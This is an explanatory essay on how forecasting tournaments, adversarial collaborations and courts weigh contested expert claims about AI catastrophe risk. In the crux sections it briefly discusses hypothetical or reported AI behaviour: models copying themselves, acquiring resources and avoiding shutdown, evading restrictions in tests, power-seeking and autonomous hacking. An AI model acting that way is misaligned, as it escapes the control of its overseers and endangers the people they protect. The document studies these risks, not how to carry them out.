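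## Does past forecasting accuracy show whom to believe about AI risk?

Checking who has been right before is much easier than following a long argument, and Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can get. A Vox journalist who couldn't tell which of two well-informed people was right about the pace of AI progress turned to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute wanted partly to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well hold any particular view of the rest of the century. The outcomes of some of the tournament's questions are now known.

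### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
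3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again.
4. Participants saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions, and could revise one last time.

The tournament's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Such prizes don't work for questions about 2100, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) had proposed rewarding people in such cases for predicting what other forecasters will say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers used it for dates after 2030 and also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

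Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts on AI.

| What AI will do by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Drive humanity extinct, or below 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimated probability of extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and four months of discussion had barely moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

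The experts were not a cross-section of people who build AI. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met.

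The estimates may also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Even a far smaller effect could matter, because the dispute is between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

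### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results, which include four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks: MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

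| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts predicted AI's performance on the olympiad about as well as Christiano did and less well than Yudkowsky.

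The odds arithmetic for expert testimony gives a rough idea of how much this should count. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than most people expected, and that probably explains most of each result. If the four outcomes amount to a single test, the ratio is only about 3 to 1, which is a reason, though not a decisive one, to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress.

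The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute looked at every subject. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. That enthusiasm brought the AI experts closer to the truth but took the climate experts further from it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A rule of trusting the people who know the technology would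 therefore have worked only for the AI questions.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't clearly beat the trend formula. The improvement from taking the median is another reason for a committee to ask many people and combine their answers, whether or not it uses Cooke's performance weights.

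### The forecasts seen from late 2026

The 2022 forecasts of AI progress look worse each year. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's mathematical olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The spending forecasts had proved wrong much earlier. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted that summer.

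Superforecasters and AI experts also estimated when a single system would do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many expert fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old video game in 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median answer was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Today's best models clearly meet the question-answering and programming requirements. It is less clear that one of them could fool suspicious judges for two hours, but 2060 now looks very late.

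Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so these errors are a poor guide to what superforecasters think now. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, similarly objected in *Not So Fast* to a contest that compared new AI models with human forecasts from 2024. Superforecasters no longer seem especially doubtful about AI progress. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expects AI to overtake superforecasters at forecasting by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

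People who worry about AI can forecast it well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark and underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills. They also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

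Comparing respondents to Epoch AI's survey with the superforecasters of 2022 is unfair, because the respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen two years of rapid progress. Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss worried people as hopelessly credulous about the technology. It gives no reason to trust the most alarmed among them more, because those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

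### From speed to danger

The institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give a legislator no simple rule for choosing between forecasters who are more worried about the long run and those who are less worried.

Part of the reason may be that 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. The questions also covered subjects as different as bioweapons and solar power, and forecasting those well may have little to do with understanding AI. Track records could still contain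 some information about long-run risk, but nobody can extract it from this tournament yet.

A more basic reason is that forecasting how fast AI will improve is a different task from forecasting what it will do to people. After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction by AI in the tournament. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' estimate had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

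The superforecasters' mistake about speed therefore matters by their own reasoning, since faster progress should raise their risk estimate several times over, as it did for experts on the later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. But the mistake explains only a small part of the disagreement. A forecaster who is badly wrong about when a powerful system will arrive may still be right that people will keep it under control, and predicting every benchmark accurately doesn't make a forecaster right that the system will try to escape.

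Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, are weak evidence about extinction risk. They seem to support the sceptics, because the participants who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know each other's views, since they are a fairly small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, which makes them something of an insider community too.

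Other people with excellent records disagree with them. Samotsvety, a small team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. That forecast came from thirteen people. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover isn't the same event as the death of a tenth of humanity. Still, a legislator who decided to believe "the best forecasters" would have to choose between groups whose estimates probably differ by a meaningful amount.

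### Base rates and AI

The record can be read as a reason to trust base rates less when the subject is AI. A *base rate* is how often something of the same kind has happened before, and superforecasters rely heavily on base rates. They worked well for both groups on natural pandemics, which have centuries of history. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters thought people had been overselling AI for 75 years and that recent progress was more of the same. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts promised. Both observations were reasonable, but a forecaster who relied on them would have been badly wrong about the benchmarks.

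That is a good reason to stop assuming that AI will disappoint because it did in the past. But the past still matters, because it includes the trend in benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's survey, some of the people who underestimated progress on the hacking test had reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend. Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, either. Open Philanthropy checked earlier forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found no overall bias towards predicting slower or faster progress than occurred.

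The other reading, which has stronger evidence, is that the record supports neither side on catastrophe. There is no trend in AI catastrophes to extrapolate, so a forecaster who abandons the old base rate still needs an argument about what powerful systems will do. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views once the risk of being proved wrong is remote. That could explain the pattern, but so could a sincere belief that the danger begins only when systems become much more capable than they were in 2022. People who forecast that nothing terrible will happen by 2100 face the same temptation to look for confirming evidence.

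A committee should consider when advanced AI might arrive separately from how dangerous it would be. It should give little weight to the superforecasters' 2022 dates for advanced AI, and ask sceptical witnesses how dangerous they think such systems would be if they arrived soon. A low estimate of risk is less reliable if it depends on AI being decades away than if it depends on safeguards working.

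### What 2030 could show

The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts' view of progress by 9 to 1; if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Other questions, on the share of people in work and the share of the American economy that comes from software, will show whether high benchmark scores have led to large changes outside the laboratories.

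The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from others in their views on extinction. A clear correlation would give legislators some reason to weight long-run estimates by track record. If the correlation is still near zero after many more questions, the case for using track records on this subject will be much weaker.

Human survival to 2100 would be very weak evidence about which group was right. It would be only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk as on the experts' 3%, so someone undecided between the two groups would become just 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. Questions about smaller harms, or about whether safeguards hold when AI systems try to get around them, would be more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked worried and sceptical forecasters to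 look together for the 2030 questions most likely to change their minds.

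## Does structured disagreement about AI risk change minds?

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never fully understood the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. If either suspicion was right, more and better discussion should have brought the two sides closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

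### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

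The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average estimate fell slightly, while their median rose.

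Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what those opponents wrote. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one important gap. The sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Nate Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith's six premises. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to list someone's arguments.

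The choice of participants limits what we can conclude from the result. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and the wider effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Their median of 20% therefore reflects the views of an insider community and is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. The institute also chose people who disagreed strongly, which left out people with moderate views, who might have been easier to persuade.

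The sceptics got extra reading on AI risk and question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern could persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case could persuade the concerned. Field had suggested that AI professionals might be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. The sceptics in this project, who were mostly forecasters rather than AI professionals, hardly changed their views after spending about two working weeks on that literature and the arguments around it.

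### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. To compare cruxes, the institute needed a measure of how much someone should expect to learn from the answer to a question.

Suppose a legislator puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates have to average out to her present one (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15.7% = 20%), because otherwise she should change her estimate today.

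Her estimate will move by about six percentage points on average, which sounds like a lot. The institute's measure, the *value of information*, is less generous. It uses relative entropy, which also appears in Cooke's calibration score. If q is her estimate now and p is her estimate once she knows the answer, the answer is worth

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is 0.0282 for a yes and 0.0061 for a no, so the question is worth 0.3 × 0.0282 + 0.7 × 0.0061, or 0.0127. The most she could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen. By the same formula, knowing that for certain would be worth 0.2 ln(1/0.2) + 0.8 ln(1/0.8), or 0.500, so the question gives her about 2.5% of the maximum. The institute uses base-10 logarithms, which give different values but the same percentage.

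In its own, slightly different example, the crux is 35% likely and the estimate if it happens is 28%. That crux scores 2.1%, about as much as the questions the concerned group found most informative.

A question about a dramatic event can score zero if the answer would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve (all the names are aliases) gave a 15% chance that AI would be behind many of the costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. She put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3%, and her estimate would not have changed if both had happened.

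Someone with a very low estimate of the risk should also think it unlikely that they will later raise it many times over. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

### The best crux and the gap it would close

A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, shows how much closer an answer should bring two people. The strongest question by 2030 was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude that the best models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Two participants whose results were typical, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, answered like this:

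| Chance of catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the institute combines into about 22%. Once they learn whether the discovery was made, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to be 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point smaller than before, a reduction of between 4% and 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35% because they measure disagreement with relative entropy instead of subtracting one forecast from the other.

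If evaluators found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now. Nearly all the expected agreement comes from the case where years pass without such a discovery and people like Yael become less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to the discovery, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

Evidence may still settle a lot despite this. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if two people both expected one question to bring them together, they would already disagree less. The participants also considered the questions one at a time, so nobody knows how they would react to several surprises at once. The institute inferred their estimates for the case where a crux didn't happen from their other answers, rather than asking for them directly.

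Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and for concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI behave as intended, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't react if the researchers did so, and settling that question would widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that if their peers changed their minds, it would be because of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means each side was partly deferring to a community the other side didn't trust.

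The median member of each group expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answers to several questions that politicians often discuss. These included whether American economic growth would average 4%, whether AI would become a partisan issue and whether the government would require tests before companies release a model. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each question, and some of the questions were badly worded. Still, a committee probably can't use growth figures to tell who is right about catastrophe.

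### Where the two sides differ

The groups disagreed much less over a longer timescale. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
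| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

These figures are rough. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%, and nobody has a track record on such questions. But 7.6% before 2100 is high for people called sceptics, and a legislator would be wrong to assume that they want nothing done. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

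The two groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

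The disagreement rested on different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics thought that large changes usually take a long time. They started from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both base rates are real, and most of the argument is about which one to use. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

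One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this last difference comes from the positions rather than the people, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects more of the same can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records. The reply would be stronger if the tournament had found that good short-run forecasters also judge long-run risk well, but so far it has not. The institute would like to test whether the same people trust long arguments on other subjects, and whether those who do are less accurate.

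### The premises behind podcast arguments

The collaboration took months and involved only 22 people. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, mapped the same dispute without recruiting participants. They used AI language models to analyse almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. The models extracted guests' conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and sorted the premises behind each conclusion into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements.

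Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests left out more than 40% of their value judgements and about a third of their causal claims, but less than a tenth of their facts. This is an example of inferential distance, as experts often skip the steps that newcomers most need to hear. A committee could ask witnesses to submit their premises in writing before they testify.

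Pessimistic conclusions rested on more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. The difference is statistically clear but too small to matter much. If a listener were 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, they would be 54% sure of the average pessimistic conclusion and 56% sure of the average optimistic one. Legislators who discount pessimists for making long arguments should discount optimists almost as much.

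Koçak and colleagues then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, looking for the points where the reasoning first split. About 40% of these points were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a serious failure.

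This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that research will help, because evidence can bear on causes and forecasts. But the guests on one podcast are an unusual sample of experts, and what they said may differ from their private reasons. Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and found nothing invented, but they didn't test how well the models identified where two speakers disagreed. The guests were also mostly explaining what they thought would happen. In an argument over a bill, they would have had to say how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and values would probably have mattered more.

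### Rivals who agree about the next few years

Two widely read pieces from April 2025 take opposite views of where AI is heading. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, describes AI systems that automate AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two sides have already argued at length. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for instance, disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including the idea that advanced AI would be slow to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a middle ground is hard to find.

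In July 2025 some members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In November the two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement.

Both sides agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres by itself. They think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check developers' systems regularly, and governments should employ enough technical staff to follow what is happening. They also think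 that very rapid AI progress inside a company, hidden from everyone else, would be dangerous.

This may be more useful to a legislator than any of the 2023 cruxes. Sceptics have reason to resist rules that make sense only if superintelligence is near, so Kapoor and Narayanan's support is much better evidence that these measures make sense without that assumption than another endorsement from someone worried about superintelligence. Their support doesn't show that every sceptic would agree, and the statement has little information on what the measures would cost.

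The shared predictions are weaker. The authors say it is "possible" that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Hardly any outcome could prove these forecasts wrong, so they are easy to agree on. Opponents can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and one of the firmer ones already looks too cautious. All the authors expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved long-open problems in mathematics, some with very little human help.

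### Cruxes that events have touched

The mathematical results also bear on the 2023 collaboration, which included a question about whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics did better on this question. But by the participants' own account, the median sceptic would have learned nothing about catastrophe from the answer, and the median concerned participant almost nothing.

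The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant because it is closer to the behaviour in the question about METR than anything known in 2023. It still doesn't settle that question, because evaluators would also have to find that models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off.

Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The question's list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking by an AI acting on its own, which arguably happened in July. But stopping a test is not obviously an attempt to disable or destroy the model, so two people could answer differently based on the same events. Anyone who writes such a question for a legislature should decide in advance who will judge the answer.

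In the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop better ones still. AI already does a growing share of the work in AI research. In a 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in AI research and software engineering, but he still presented it as a normal technology. This isn't necessarily stubbornness, because both teams had predicted that automating part of the research would speed it up only moderately, as the remaining parts would hold it back. AI research that no longer needed people would be much harder to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis.

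### What an observer can learn

The researchers who disagreed about Linda the bank teller, or about theories of consciousness, could test their views with an experiment. The participants in the AI project disagreed about what would happen by 2100 and had to stop in May 2023, long before events could test their predictions, so their failure to agree is weak evidence that nothing could change their minds.

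An undecided legislator can learn more from the cruxes than the participants did, because Blake and Yael each trusted their own view and so expected to learn little from METR's findings. The median concerned participant gave the discovery a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If it happens, it is 25 to 1 evidence for the concerned group's view of what AI will be able to do, and a legislator who started at 50% should become about 96% confident in that view. If it hasn't happened by the start of 2031, the evidence favours the sceptics' view by only about 1.3 to 1 (99% against 75%), and the same legislator should become about 57% confident in it.

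This calculation simplifies by treating each group as one person with the median view. It also applies to AI's abilities, not directly to the danger. Some concerned participants said such a discovery would reassure them a little, because it would show that evaluators were catching the problem in time. A legislator would still have to judge whether people could control a system with those abilities. But the groups wrote down their forecasts in 2023, so an observer can check them in 2030 even if none of the 22 participants changes their mind.

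## How courts weigh contested expert claims

The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks in 2023 were free to keep their original views, but a court has to reach a judgment. In American courts, judges deal with contested experts partly by deciding which of them a jury may hear. To decide, a judge usually has to rely almost entirely on briefs from each side's lawyers and hired experts.

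### The judge as gatekeeper

For much of the twentieth century, many American judges admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant field generally accepted the method behind it. In 1993 the Supreme Court gave federal judges a harder job. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* was a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and the Court told judges to examine an expert's method themselves. It suggested some questions, now called the *Daubert factors*:

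- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it been through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do any standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for admitting expert testimony in US federal courts. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on enough facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The committee behind the 2023 amendment thought too many judges had been leaving some of these questions to the jury.

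The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the expert's reasoning is reliable, not to whether the danger the expert describes will occur. A witness could tell a jury that a dam had a 2% chance of failing if a sound method produced that figure.

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction does badly on the Daubert factors. Nobody can test it before the trial ends, nobody knows its error rate, and the experts are split. A narrower claim, for example that a particular model tries to get around its restrictions in 3% of test runs, does much better because another laboratory can repeat the test. Judges who apply the factors strictly therefore end up close to the fifth view and share its weakness, which is that they may exclude a true claim because nobody can test it yet. The side with the burden of proof will then probably lose.

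Judges also need to understand the factors to apply them. Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found that they overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must make claims that evidence could prove wrong. About as few clearly understood error rates. The judges understood peer review and general acceptance much better.

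The survey is 25 years old, and explaining falsifiability to an interviewer is harder than recognising an untestable claim after reading the briefs in a real case. The pattern is still worrying, because judges who can't use the two factors that concern the science have to rely on the two that concern what other scientists think of it. They are then judging the experts, as the first view recommends, but readers of their written opinions may think they have judged the argument.

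### Advice from outside the two camps

Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so they don't have to depend entirely on the parties' witnesses. An appointed expert must tell both sides what he or she has found. Either side may then question the expert under oath, and may still call experts of its own. Judges seldom appoint experts, partly because American lawyers expect to control the evidence.

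The best-known use of court-appointed experts came when thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, many of them saying that the implants had caused immune and connective tissue diseases. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge coordinating the federal cases, set up a national science panel. A separate group of neutral advisers looked for candidates, and Pointer appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They reviewed the research, including studies that the lawyers sent them, and reported in late 1998 that they had found no good evidence of a link between implants and these diseases.

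The court recorded the panel's testimony so that judges elsewhere could use it, and claims about these diseases became much harder to win. But the findings came too late for Dow Corning, one of the main manufacturers, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Pointer's panel also had two advantages that a panel on AI catastrophe would lack: its four scientists could study the health of women who already had implants, and they came from large fields in which most people had taken no side.

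Australian courts have adopted *concurrent evidence*, in which the parties' own experts testify together. The opposing experts usually meet before the trial without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial, the judge leads a discussion of the disputed points, and the experts can answer and question each other directly. This is a short adversarial collaboration in which the experts don't run a new experiment. It would suit a case about AI in which the experts accept the same facts but differ about what to infer from them. It also demands more of the judge, who has to notice when the more confident expert is merely talking over the other one.

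A judge can also ask for a *tutorial*, in which the parties explain the science before anyone argues about the law. After San Francisco and Oakland sued five oil companies over the costs of rising seas, Judge William Alsup held a public tutorial on climate change in March 2018 and gave both sides a list of questions to answer. Chevron's lawyer accepted the main international scientific assessment that humans are warming the climate, which removed a question many people had expected the parties to dispute. Alsup dismissed the cases three months later because he thought the other branches of government should deal with the problem. An appeals court later set aside the dismissal over a question of jurisdiction.

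### Who may write a neutral guide?

While a tutorial helps one judge in one case, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* is meant to help all federal judges. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, first published it in 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos (2026) that she used the manual to supplement, and sometimes replace, what the lawyers told her.

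The fourth edition came out in December 2025 with new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science. On January 29, 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw the climate chapter. On February 6, about five weeks after publication, the Center's director replied in a single sentence that the Center had omitted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

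The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website for another six months. In July President Trump ordered officials to look into the Academies' federal funding. On August 7 the Academies took the chapter down while they reviewed how they had produced it. The journalist Lesley Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that the Academies said the review was not about "the validity of climate science".

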